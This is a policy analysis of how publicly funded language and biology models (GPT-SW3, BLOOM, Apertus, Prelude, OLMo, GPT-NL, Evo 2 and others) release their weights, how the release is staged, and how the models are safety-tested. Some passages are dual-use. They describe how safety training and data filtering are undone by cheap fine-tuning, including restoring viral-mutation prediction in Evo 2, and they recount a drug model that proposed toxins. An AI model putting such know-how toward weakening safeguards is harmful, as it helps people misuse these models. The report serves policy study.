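The schedule leaves a tolerable three months for the partners' own tests, but three months is too short for the gated stage because applicants have to hear about the model, apply, get approval and get computing time before they can discover anything. The partners might have only six weeks of useful results by month 36.

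The two owners decide on full release, unless a security recommendation or a restricted call gives the funder a say. The default rule for joint owners, which requires 45 days' notice and fair compensation, suits gated access quite well. If the university gives notice in month 31, it can start approving researchers in month 33 even if the company is unenthusiastic. The university probably cannot publish the weights openly without the company's agreement.

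After month 36, the harder problem is getting anyone to decide. The consortium no longer meets, and the people who understand the test results may have new jobs. The partners' consortium agreement, which projects of this kind normally have to sign, should therefore name who will decide, by what date, and what happens if they don't. Keeping the weights restricted is the better default, since the partners can still publish them later.

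The other difficulty is money, because the grant covers only the final report and costs that arise during the project. Hosting the gated weights costs little, since sites such as Hugging Face will store the files and let the developer approve each download. The main expense is staff time. Reviewing forty applications a month at an hour each would take one person about a week, and from month 37 the university has to pay for that time.

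Hosted access is much more expensive. If a suitable server rents for €10 an hour, a year of hosting costs €87,600. Paying for that year in advance, in month 35, probably wouldn't work, because under the model agreement a cost must also be necessary for carrying out the project, and the hosting would take place after the project ended. Buying a server doesn't solve the problem either, because by default the grant pays only for depreciation for actual use during the project. If the partners buy a €120,000 machine at the end of month 30 and write it off evenly over five years, they can claim six months of depreciation, or €12,000.

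The funder could agree to extend the project to month 42, which would make another six months of hosting and vetting eligible for reimbursement. But the maximum grant would not rise, so the partners would need money left over. They can usually move savings between parts of the budget without the funder's approval, although the extension itself needs an amendment. Applicants should also check whether a call includes an obligation to keep a service running after the project ends. The annotations give the example of maintaining a project website, which can continue to be required after the funding stops.

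The funder has a fairly strong position until it makes the final payment. Advance and interim payments stop at 90 per cent of the grant, so at least €300,000 is still outstanding in month 36. If the partners had promised open weights by then and offered only gated access, the funder could take its reduction out of that sum. After the final payment it would have to ask for money back, and after about month 65 it could no longer open a formal review. It could still request information and carry out internal checks, which have no such time limit, but it is unlikely to put much effort into pursuing one old model.

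Because these partners promised nothing about open weights, the funder has little to enforce. It can insist that they try to get the model used and can invoke the emergency clause, but it cannot order a full release just because the gated stage went well.

A funder that wants more influence over the decision to publish could make that decision a deliverable. In month 36 the partners would submit a document giving their test results, the approved users' findings, and whether they intend to publish. This would suit the timetable better than promising full release in month 42, which cannot sensibly be a deliverable of a project that ended six months earlier. The partners could also list a failed misuse test among the project's "critical risks", which beneficiaries report on in the funder's online system during the project. The funder would then learn of problems early without having to approve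 anything. If the partners decide to publish and expect a lot of press coverage, they must tell the funder beforehand in any case.

### GPT-SW3

Sweden has tried staged release with public money for GPT-SW3, a family of language models for Swedish and the other Nordic languages, with 126 million to 40 billion parameters. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, says it built the models with the research institute RISE and the research programme WASP. Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, supported the work through three contracts. According to WASP's *Open release of GPT-SW3*, the models were trained on Berzelius, a supercomputer in Linköping that the Swedish Research Council helps to fund.

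*GPT-SW3 Pre-release* (Gillblad, 2023) announced the restricted stage on 23 January 2023. Gillblad worried that people could use the models to write hateful or misleading text, and that the models might contain sensitive information and biases from their training data. Applicants had to promise not to use the models harmfully and to share what they learned. AI Sweden approved each applicant by hand.

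The models' technical paper, *GPT-SW3* (2023), describes the release plan as a compromise between openness and caution. People and organisations in the Nordic language-technology community could use the models for research only, under a slightly modified version of BigScience's responsible-use licence for BLOOM. The developers wanted to hear about flaws before deciding on an open release.

AI Sweden opened the GPT-SW3 models on 16 November 2023. The licence history on the download page of one of the smaller models, *gpt-sw3-356m* (AI Sweden, 2023), shows that a new licence was added the day before. This is a modified version of Apache 2, a common open-source licence, and allows users to change the models, pass them on and sell products based on them. A funder that accepts only standard open-source licences would still need to read the modifications.

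The paper puts the restricted stage at about six months, although the two announcements are almost ten months apart. Perhaps the developers had enough feedback by the summer and spent the rest of the time preparing the release.

*Open release of GPT-SW3* (Sahlgren, 2023) gives users' feedback as the reason for opening the models and reports that the restricted stage revealed "no significant flaws or adversarial effects". This is weak evidence of safety, because the users were researchers who had applied by name and promised not to misuse the models, and so were unlikely to use them for purposes such as spreading propaganda. The paper's release plan does not name any result that would have kept the weights closed. The developers also considered the debate about apocalyptic risks from language models "greatly exaggerated" and thought that funders should support open models for smaller languages.

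Opening the models was probably still the right decision. On 13 English-language tests, the largest GPT-SW3 model averaged 0.497, against 0.489 for GPT-NeoX, a model half its size whose weights were already public. GPT-SW3's advantage was better Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Any extra risk was therefore likely to be in those languages, from the hateful and misleading text that Gillblad had mentioned. A hosted stage open to the general public would have tested for this better than a gated one for researchers.

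The November release also included versions trained to follow instructions, which are easier for a casual misuser to use than the base models. Sahlgren announced them together with the base models and did not mention separate tests. A project that fine-tunes its model during the restricted stage should treat the result as a new model and test it again before publication.

The developers learned a good deal about what people wanted. In a separate validation project, organisations tried the models on real tasks, and the paper reports a clear need for models that users can alter and run on their own machines. Hosted access, however safe, would not have met that need. One participant in the restricted stage told AI Sweden that being able to alter and run the models locally would matter most for government bodies and companies with valuable information.

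GPT-SW3 had two advantages over the invented project. Its developers had several contracts to draw on, so they may not have depended on a single end date, and AI Sweden is a standing organisation whose staff could keep approving applicants for as long as necessary. If the university and its partner ran a gated stage of the same length from month 33, it would end between month 39 and month 43, well after their funding ended. The simplest remedy is to finish training in month 24. Gated access could then begin in month 27 and fall almost entirely within the grant, but the model would be slightly weaker and the partners would have six months less to prepare for training it.

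## How publicly funded language-model projects have released their weights

AI Sweden restricted access to GPT-SW3 at first and opened it later. Most comparable projects have put their weights online for anyone to download from the start. Of the six projects described here, only the Dutch GPT-NL still requires an application for access to its weights, mainly for copyright and financial reasons. There is no documented case of a capability test delaying or stopping a release by any of the six.

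### BLOOM

BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, built BLOOM. French public research bodies gave it an estimated €3 million worth of computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. Researchers who get free time on French national machines must generally publish their results, but a paper is enough to meet that condition, so BigScience seems to have released the weights by choice.

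BigScience finished training BLOOM, its 176-billion-parameter model, on 6 July 2022 and released it on 12 July. The model's Responsible AI Licence lets anyone use, alter and pass it on, even commercially. The licence forbids certain uses, including spreading false information to harm people, giving medical advice and predicting whether somebody will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model has to impose the same restrictions. The licence also gives BigScience the right to restrict misuse remotely, but this right has little effect once somebody has downloaded the model.

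BigScience's paper on BLOOM reports a test of social bias that used pairs of sentences, one of them a stereotype. In both English and French, BLOOM gave the stereotype the higher probability about half the time, as an unbiased model would. The paper documents no test of whether BLOOM could help with cyberattacks or weapons. Hardly anyone ran such tests in 2022, and six days would have been too short for them anyway.

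### Apertus

The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built the Apertus family of models, largely with their own staff and their own supercomputer, Alps. These public institutions therefore seem to have set the release terms themselves, rather than taking them from a funding call.

In September 2025 the Apertus project published models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It released other materials with the weights, including the training code, data preparation scripts and intermediate checkpoints, all under permissive licences (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). It also published the artificial texts it had added to the training data so that other researchers could study memorisation and data poisoning, which means corrupting a model through its training data.

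The Apertus team dealt with copyright and privacy before training. Many websites have a robots.txt file that lists what automated crawlers may not collect. The team applied the opt-outs it found in January 2025 to older copies of the web too, so it removed pages even when the publisher had opted out only recently. It also filtered out toxic text and personal information.

It then used a training method called Goldfish to stop the model from reproducing its training text word for word. Normally a model learns to predict every token in a text, but Goldfish leaves some tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights. When the model later starts to reproduce a passage, it has to guess those tokens, and after a wrong guess its output tends to diverge from the original. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of passages repeated 128 times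 in training, though they also describe some failures.

This work made it easier to publish the weights. A model that can reproduce private records or whole newspaper articles may be illegal to distribute, and its developer would find that out only after paying for the training.

One of the team's safety tests covers nine kinds of harm, including enabling discrimination, responding badly to someone at risk of self-harm, and enabling dangerous actions. The team also tried prompts from malicious and misguided users, and found faults in existing safety tests, including a tool that wrongly marked a response as toxic. Most of this testing concerns the chat version's behavior, which a user can change with a little fine-tuning. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe no result that would have stopped the release. Their safety advice is for people who deploy the model, who they say should first do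 "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing".

*Apertus 70B 2509*, Swiss AI's official download page for the larger model, describes it as fully open. A copy of Swiss AI's page for the smaller model includes a request that users share their contact information before downloading. This gating is very light, since it creates a record of users but apparently involves no judgment about who should have the weights.

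In 2026 the same institutions released a successor under Apache 2.0. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), it understands images and audio and is better at reasoning and using software tools. Tool use makes a model more useful for automated cyberattacks as well as for office work, which would be a good reason to run new misuse tests, but the announcement documents none. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in the announcement that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

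### Prelude 9B

OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European universities, companies and computing centres, has a budget of €37.4 million, of which the EU's Digital Europe Programme pays €20.6 million. The 2024 call required the weights, algorithms and training data to be available under an open licence, but only to European actors. The consortium released Prelude 9B on 3 December 2026 under Apache 2.0, which has no geographical restriction. The Commission presumably accepted this. Either way, the call's geographical limit has no practical effect on Prelude, because people outside Europe can download it.

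OpenEuroLLM's announcement, *Prelude 9B*, lists the base model, checkpoints, training data and code, training logs and test results. Only the data for the last phase of training is still missing, because the consortium is preparing it for publication. The consortium warns that the model has not been "instruction-tuned, aligned, or safety-filtered". It has no refusal behaviour, and the consortium advises against using it as a chatbot without further work.

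Releasing the model without safety training is less reckless than it sounds, because such training is easy to undo once the weights are public and so offers fairly weak protection. A base model is also awkward to misuse casually, because it only continues text. Most of the model's training text came from collections that other groups had already published.

The stronger criticism is that OpenEuroLLM released versions of its model some time before anyone could test the finished model for dangerous abilities. It published checkpoints during training, on a page that described the evaluation as "ongoing". The consortium saved a checkpoint every 2,400 steps over a run of about 1.19 million steps, for a total of almost 500. Each published checkpoint came with a quick check of whether the model wrote coherent text, in which it completed four simple sentences (one began "The capital of France is")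 in each of 36 languages.

Those early checkpoints were weaker than the final model because they came from before the last fifth of training, when the developers gradually make smaller adjustments to the weights. But developers who publish checkpoints during training also have to test them during training if the results are to affect the release. This would not have been hard with Prelude's schedule. The consortium could have run a standard set of misuse tests on each checkpoint before publishing it, and stopped publishing if the scores rose sharply.

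Cornelißen (2026), in *Prelude 9B*, found that other people had uploaded their own versions to Hugging Face within a day of the release. The weights take up about 18 gigabytes and run on a single graphics card with enough memory.

*A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* lists AI safety among the things the OpenEuroLLM consortium plans to evaluate in all official EU languages, and the call made validation of the model's safety a performance indicator. The Prelude announcement reports language and knowledge benchmarks but no safety test. The consortium promised to release a version that follows instructions within weeks, and it is also working on a 32-billion-parameter model. Those two releases will be a better test of its approach to safety, since both should be more useful than Prelude to someone who wants to misuse them.

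### OLMo

The American OLMo models come from Ai2, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up. In August 2025 the NSF and the chip company NVIDIA announced that they would give Ai2 $152 million, including $75 million of public money, to build open models for science.

Almeida (2026), in *NSF and NVIDIA Are Spending $152 Million to Build an Open AI*, describes openness as part of the funding terms. Every model must come with the weights, data, code and documentation that researchers need to analyse it, alter it or retrain it from scratch. Almeida writes for a company that sells help with grant applications and is plainly enthusiastic about the award, so his account is better evidence of the award's purpose than of its exact legal wording. He describes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. He acknowledges that fully open releases may enable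 misuse, and takes the project's view to be that the scientific benefits outweigh this risk.

Ai2 published fully open models well before the award. It released the first OLMo in February 2024 and Olmo 3, with up to 32 billion parameters, in November 2025, both under Apache 2.0 and without gating. In March 2026, Almeida still expected the first models funded by the award to come later that year.

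In 2023 Ai2 published Dolma, the text collection used to train the first OLMo, under its own licence for "medium risk" material, which set conditions on use. In April 2024 it switched Dolma to a standard open-data licence.

Ai2 tests its chat models on public safety benchmarks, which measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it mistakenly refuses harmless ones. These scores help people who want to build a chatbot, but they are much less informative about open weights, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Ai2 publishes code that makes this easier. It has not documented a test of dangerous abilities as a condition for releasing OLMo.

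### LLM-jp

Japan's LLM-jp began in 2023 as a research community around the National Institute of Informatics, a public institute in Tokyo. Several programmes of the education and industry ministries have provided its public funding and computing. From the start, its policy was to publish everything, including discussions and failures. As with Apertus, the commitment to openness came from the developers, though the ministries were willing to fund it.

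The LLM-jp community published a 13-billion-parameter model in October 2023 and a 172-billion-parameter model in December 2024. The larger model is part of the third generation, LLM-jp-3, and has its own terms of use. The smaller models in that generation use the Apache 2.0 license.

LLM-jp's most interesting safety work is AnswerCarefully, a dataset of 1,800 questions that need careful handling, each with a reference answer. Its researchers wrote the questions in Japanese instead of translating American ones, because which questions are sensitive depends partly on the country. The project uses the dataset to train and test its chat models. The dataset is valuable, but it has the same limit as other work on refusals once the weights are public, and LLM-jp has not documented using a test of dangerous abilities to decide whether to publish a model.

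### GPT-NL

GPT-NL is a Dutch model from the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency provided €13.5 million on behalf of the economics ministry. In *GPT‑NL*, TNO promises open-source code and detailed information about the dataset, but puts the weights under a "controlled licence".

TNO's main reason is that it wants to know who uses the model so that it can tell them about updates, for example after a data owner withdraws its material. It also mentions security and regulatory compliance, but does not describe a specific danger.

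The subsidy conditions also discourage open release of GPT-NL's weights. The weights are available on request, at a price that has to cover running costs, because the conditions require this, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026). A developer could in theory publish the weights and earn money from hosting and support, but charging is much harder when anyone can download them.

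The publishers also had a strong influence. GPT-NL trains only on material it has clear permission to use, and the association of Dutch commercial news publishers supplied decades of archives. According to Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), the publishers received nothing in advance, and the contributors are to share half of the net licence revenue. If TNO gave the weights away, the publishers would lose their share of that revenue.

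The publishers also worried that people would extract their articles from the model. TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), a progress report, mentions extra technical measures against this but does not explain them. According to the report, TNO first planned to let contributors withdraw at any time, then realised that it could not keep retraining the model or ensure that every customer had the newest version. If a publisher leaves, TNO will instead either block its content from the model's output or keep paying until a new version is out.

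GPT-NL left Wikipedia out of its training data. Wikipedia's licence requires people who adapt its text to share the result on the same terms, and according to Open Future, the developers feared that this might oblige them to release the model as open source. Paul Keller, who wrote the Open Future piece, thinks this is almost certainly a misreading of the licence. If he is right, the project could have used this large body of good Dutch text and still withheld the weights.

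In February 2026 five pilot projects started testing the model. The interior ministry funded three of them, and the other two were at TNO and the NFI. A TNO team installs the model on the customer's own machines, so these organisations hold the weights. In June the model was still not publicly available, but TNO planned to release it more widely in the second half of the year, to researchers as well as paying customers.

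TNO says that it excluded harmful content from the training data. This is one of the more durable safeguards for a model whose weights are released. Its progress report covers benchmarks for tasks such as summarising but documents no test for misuse.

### The six projects compared

| Project | Public support | What the funder required | Weights released | Licence and gating | Documented safety tests | Weights withheld, and why |
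|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Computing time worth about €3 million | Publication of research results | July 2022 | Responsible AI Licence with forbidden uses, no gating | Social bias, with stereotypes preferred about half the time | None |
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions' own staff and supercomputer | No separate funding call | September 2025, successor in 2026 | Permissive, with contact details requested for at least one model | Nine kinds of harm, plus trial prompts from malicious and misguided users | None |
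| Prelude 9B | €20.6 million from the EU | Weights, algorithms and data under an open licence for European actors | December 2026, with checkpoints earlier | Apache 2.0, no gating | None | None |
| OLMo | $75 million from the NSF, beside $77 million from NVIDIA | Fully open models | From February 2024, before the award | Apache 2.0, no gating | Refusal benchmarks for chat models | None |
| LLM-jp | Several programmes of two Japanese ministries | Support for open research models | From October 2023 | Apache 2.0 for smaller models, separate terms for the largest | Japanese questions that need careful handling | None |
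| GPT-NL | €13.5 million from the Dutch government | Prices that recover running costs | Pilot users only, from February 2026 | Controlled licence, on request | None | From the general public, because of copyright, revenue and the wish to reach users |

### What the restrictions protect

BLOOM's list of forbidden uses is the only restriction in the table that is clearly meant to protect the public from misuse. Like other licence terms, it is hard to enforce once the weights are public. Apertus and Prelude, which came later, have standard permissive licences. These are simpler for companies and public bodies, and the developers of both models lost little by leaving out such hard-to-enforce restrictions.

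Copyright and privacy have had much more effect, mostly on the training data. Apertus and GPT-NL started from similar concerns but adopted opposite release policies. The Swiss Apertus team used text from the open web, removed material whose owners had opted out, and limited the model's ability to recite the rest. It could then publish the weights because it owed the owners nothing. The Dutch GPT-NL team got access to text by promising the owners future revenue, and it has to control the weights to keep that promise.

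In December 2025 the Norwegian government obtained press articles for training public language models, under an agreement with publishers that also covers the models' public release. The National Library of Norway describes the licence as a version of Apache 2.0 with added restrictions on use. The Norwegian press therefore helped set the conditions for open weights, whereas the Dutch press has a financial interest in keeping them closed, probably because the two countries pay publishers differently.

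GPT-NL's arrangements would suit a developer worried about safety quite well. TNO knows who has the model, can contact every user and has a contract with each of them. If a tester later found that the model had a dangerous capability, TNO could ask the few organisations using it to stop, while OpenEuroLLM, in the same position, could only post a notice. TNO built this system for newspapers, but a funder that wanted gated access for a riskier model could copy most of it.

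### Why no capability test decided a release

The safety tests in the table measure bias, refusals or the tone of answers. A test could justify withholding weights if the project first removed the model's refusals and then compared its dangerous abilities with those of models already online. None of the six projects has documented running such a test before releasing its weights.

Cost only partly excuses a lack of testing, because simulating a cyberattack with an open model is cheap. Designing the tests and finding people who can interpret the results is expensive, and a university group that specialises in Dutch or Romansh may not have anyone with that expertise. A funder could pay one specialist team to test all the models it supports, which would cost less than having each project arrange its own tests.

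The developers may also have judged, reasonably, that their models were too weak for such tests to matter. But apart from Schlag's remark about frontier models, they mostly haven't stated that argument, and readers have to infer it from the models' benchmark scores.

### How the models compare with the leading open weights

In 2022, BLOOM was the largest language model that anyone could download without applying. However, Meta's OPT, which was about the same size and available to researchers on request, was more accurate in Stanford University's comparison later that year. LLM-jp's largest model beat GPT-3.5 on Japanese tests in December 2024, but by then GPT-3.5 was two years old and much stronger open models were available.

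Apertus had a similar gap. The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* reported that the 70B chat model usually scored below Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on knowledge and reasoning. Those open-weight models were the same size and were then nine and twelve months old. The Apertus model also trailed an earlier OLMo model with less than half as many parameters. Olmo 3 came closer to the leading models, but in Ai2's own comparison its best version was still slightly behind a Qwen model of the same size released seven months earlier.

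Prelude has done better for its size. In the consortium's German results, which Cornelißen examined, Prelude beat Apertus 8B and Olmo 3 7B but was noticeably behind Qwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Prelude and Qwen3.5 9B had about the same average across many languages. The consortium produced these figures itself and had not checked specifically whether the German test questions also appeared in the training data. Even if the scores are accurate, a small model that roughly equals another small model adds little risk when people can also download far larger ones, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro.

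GPT-NL, the only model in the group with restricted weights, seems to be among the weakest. Open Future reports on an analysis by Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the NFI's part of the project until September 2025. On each of four Dutch tests, at least two of three comparison models beat GPT-NL, although none of the three was built for Dutch. On factual knowledge, it did barely better than random guessing. Apertus 8B, a smaller model, beat it on all four tests. The figures are for GPT-NL before instruction training, which may improve them a little, but they make it very unlikely that the restrictions have kept a dangerous ability from the public.

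The AI Act uses training compute to decide which models may pose a systemic risk. The estimates below are for the largest model with public weights from each project, and assume six operations per parameter for each training token. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese open model behind R1, is included for comparison, counting only the parameters it uses for each token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
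|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Prelude 9B | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| LLM-jp-3 | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |

All the publicly funded models were trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, the level at which the law presumes systemic risk. Apertus came closest, at just under two thirds of that, and used almost twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. Yet DeepSeek-V3 was much better at reasoning and came out nine months earlier. Compute is a poor guide to what a publicly funded model can do, because these teams use much of it on languages and openly available data that do little for the abilities people worry about. If a public team adopted DeepSeek's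 methods, it could build a far more capable model than Apertus without using more compute.

General benchmarks can also miss the areas in which a public model is ahead. Apertus consistently beat Llama-3.3-70B at translating between German and six varieties of Romansh, a language with perhaps 60,000 speakers. A scammer writing to them in Romansh would have found Apertus more useful than a model that was stronger overall. The possible harm is small, and Romansh speakers probably gain much more from having a model that works well in their language. But a project that aims to be the best at something should test for misuse in that area first, because that is where its weights add a capability that people could not already download.

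## Publicly funded biology models and the case for withholding

Developers of biology models usually aim to be the best at one narrow task. Some models predict how a mutation will change a protein, and others design new proteins, drug molecules or stretches of DNA. A few of these capabilities could also help someone make a virus or a toxin more dangerous.

Biology is the hardest test for open-science rules because a university group can lead its niche, whereas publicly funded language models have trailed the commercial leaders. Sharing is also normal in biology, where researchers have deposited gene sequences in public databases for decades, partly because journals and funders require it.

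Chatbot safeguards are of little help with biology models. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that a protein or genome model works on sequences and cannot detect the user's intent, so it cannot refuse a request. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that such tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and probably need their own policy.

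Rules based on computing power mostly don't cover these models. The largest known training runs in biology used around 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and most used far less. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) notes that the White House set a lower threshold for biology models in its 2023 order on AI. Developers had to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training used more than 10^23 operations, compared with 10^26 for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

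The danger so far is limited. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which a new human pathogen designed by AI worked in the laboratory, and they consider the need for practical laboratory skill a substantial barrier. But researchers have used the Evo family of genome models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs were viable. A published tool may also become easier to misuse over time, because general-purpose AI agents are increasingly able to operate such tools for people who couldn't do so themselves.

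### What the RAND and Epoch surveys counted

Two surveys have tried to measure how open and how risky these tools are. RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced one, the Global Risk Index. For the other, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio commissioned the research group Epoch AI to build a database that covers more models in less detail.

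| | Global Risk Index | Epoch AI's database |
|---|---|---|
| Tools found | 1,131 | 1,196, released since September 2024 |
| Tools examined closely | 57 | 72 |
| Openness | 47 of the 57 have at least one open-source component | 58% share code to run the model, 46% training data, 23% weights |
| Safeguards | — | 3.2% of models, or 1.4% without the leading chatbots |
| Share with public funding | — | — |

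*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the first method. The researchers defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and predicting pathogens' properties, then searched for tools and chose 57 leading ones. They scored each tool on abilities relevant to misuse and on its maturity and availability, then combined the scores. Chan and colleagues give the total number of tools as 1,107 instead of 1,131, but the difference is too small to matter.

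RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber". Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5 per cent) were fully open source. Availability was part of the score, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red.

More tellingly, the index found no correlation between a tool's dangerous abilities and how easy it was to obtain. If developers had been restricting access according to risk, the more dangerous tools should have been harder to get. There was evidently no strong relationship, though with only 57 tools the researchers could have missed a weak one.

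Language models screened about 34,000 papers for Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* and extracted details from those that described a relevant model. Staff reviewed 72 notable models by hand and checked every reported safeguard. Only 2.5 per cent of the models had a documented risk assessment before release. Bengio and colleagues cite another survey of 375 biological tools, which found that only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

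Most of these models do things like predicting whether a drug will bind to its target and need no protection against misuse, so a low rate of safeguards is not in itself alarming. The figure also covers only the safeguards that developers wrote down. Epoch AI did not judge whether those safeguards work, and it could not see drug companies' in-house models or read papers that it would have had to buy one by one.

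Less than a quarter of the models have open weights, but caution is probably not the reason, since only 3.8 per cent are available solely through a programming interface. Many academics publish only their code and data. For a large language model, this would prevent most people from using the model, because repeating the training costs millions. The smallest biology models take about a day to train on a single graphics processor, so anyone with the code and data can make their own weights. A funder that let such a project withhold its weights but required open code and data would therefore provide little protection.

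Nobody seems to know how many of the models had public funding. Epoch AI's database has fields for developers, training data and size, but none for funders. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Global Risk Index does not name the tools it rated. Outsiders therefore cannot look up who paid for the thirteen Red ones. Universities produced the vast majority of the models in Epoch AI's database, which suggests that public grants paid for many of them. But companies are much more prominent among the notable models, and the most dangerous tools could come from universities or companies.

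### The drug-discovery experiment of 2022

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for new medicines. For a conference on threats from new technology, its researchers tested whether their drug-design model could propose poisons instead. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. The company made none of them, and turning a candidate into a weapon would take much more work. But the researchers admitted that, despite years of studying toxicity to avoid it, they had never seriously considered this use of their work.

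Their 2022 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* acknowledges NIH grants for the company's machine-learning software, though the experiment itself was a side project. The grants came from a small-business programme that lets companies keep control of the technology they develop so that they can sell it.

The model was a commercial product, so the company could keep it private without breaking a promise. The researchers wrote that they would restrict any future models they offered to the public or put them behind a programming interface. They recommended hosted access more widely, with code and data available on request, and pointed to the waiting list OpenAI had used for GPT-3. They also suggested a hotline for reporting misuse to the authorities.

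A university group with the same model and an ordinary research grant would have been in a weaker position to withhold it, especially if the group had promised to share its software. It would have learned of the danger only by running an experiment that no funder had asked for.

Withholding this one model probably did little to prevent misuse, as the researchers recognised. It resembled open-source software that was already available, and much of the toxicity data was public. Restricting access is more useful for the first model with a new ability than for one of several similar models.

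### Evo 2 and the viruses left out of its training

Evo 2 is a genome model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and its partners. They trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all kinds of organisms, but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Their stated aim was to avoid spreading an ability to "manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". They published the weights in 2025, in versions of up to 40 billion parameters.

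Arc relies mainly on private donors, so Evo 2 is better evidence of how the field handles risk than of what a public funder requires. Its developers deliberately made the model bad at one subject and then published it, instead of withholding it. This approach would satisfy even a strict demand for open weights. If it worked, it would resolve much of the conflict between open-science mandates and safety in biology.

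Three later studies tested whether the gap in Evo 2's knowledge, or a similar one, survives fine-tuning.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on viral sequences. For close relatives of the viruses in the new data, the model caught up in less than an hour on one graphics processor. For more distant relatives, it improved partly in one case and hardly at all in another. The group also tested how well the model ranked the effects of mutations in human viruses, on a scale where 0 means no relationship with laboratory results and 1 means perfect agreement. After about 29 processor-hours, its score rose from 0.03 to 0.16, close to the score of a protein model trained without any exclusions. Evo 2 already had some of the relevant knowledge before fine-tuning, presumably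 because viruses share much with the organisms left in its training data.

A score of 0.16 is still poor. Wei and colleagues state that their findings do not show a current real-world threat.

For the second test, Black, Hanke and colleagues fine-tuned the same version on 110 harmful human viruses (*Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, 2025). They then asked it to identify mutations that help the virus behind Covid-19, which was not in the fine-tuning data, escape the immune system. The original model did no better than chance (0.5 on the measure they used). The fine-tuned one scored 0.59, and EVEscape, a specialised tool, scored 0.8. Fine-tuning therefore restored some ability, but a better tool for this task was already available. Black and colleagues did not test whether the model could design viruses, which would be the more worrying ability. They also left their code and some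 details of their method out of the paper, but offered to share them on reasonable request.

Neither study could measure how much ability the exclusion had removed, because no version of Evo 2 trained with the viruses exists for comparison. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from AISI, avoided this problem by training matching models from scratch, with and without viral proteins, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at those proteins and left their performance on others almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because larger models are the greater concern.

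Fine-tuning then undid nearly all of it. Even for the largest model, this took at most about $80 of computing. That is less than half a per cent of the computing used to train the model, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. But the cost rises with model size, and fine-tuning requires the missing data and some skill in machine learning.

Filtering the training data seems to be the hardest safeguard to remove, but these results show its limits. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that someone could reverse it for less than $100 in a language model of about 7 billion parameters too. A funder should therefore not treat filtering as a substitute for deciding whether to publish.

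Developers have tried other ways to make published weights safer. Chan and colleagues describe "weight locking", which alters a genome model so that ordinary fine-tuning works less well, but informed attackers recovered some of the abilities. Another technique concentrates the sensitive knowledge in a small part of the model, which the developer can remove. One training run then produces a complete model for approved users and a reduced one for everyone else. This would suit a grant project well because releasing the reduced model could meet a promise of open weights, though that model would still need the same fine-tuning tests as Evo 2.

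### What funders ask for

The clearest rule on biology models comes from the NIH and is meant to protect privacy. In 2025 the agency told researchers who use its controlled human genomic data that they may not share generative models trained on those data, or the models' parameters, with people who lack permission to see the data. If a model has memorised study participants' genomes, publishing its weights might reveal them.

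This rule is unusually strict for model weights. The researcher doesn't have to show that a particular model leaks anything, because the restriction follows from the choice of training data. It therefore applies before training starts, while the project is still writing its sharing plans, so nobody has to make a difficult decision in the last month of the grant. But the rule covers human genomes, and the sequences of most dangerous viruses are in public databases, so a model trained only on those viral sequences would fall outside it.

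US policy on dangerous biological research is instead based on the experiment being done. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 directed federal agencies to stop funding certain "gain-of-function" research abroad and to suspend other dangerous research of this kind until new rules were ready. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the order covers work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. According to Chan and colleagues, the government introduced a policy in July 2026 that prohibits federal support for defined types of this research and sets up risk-based oversight of other life-science work.

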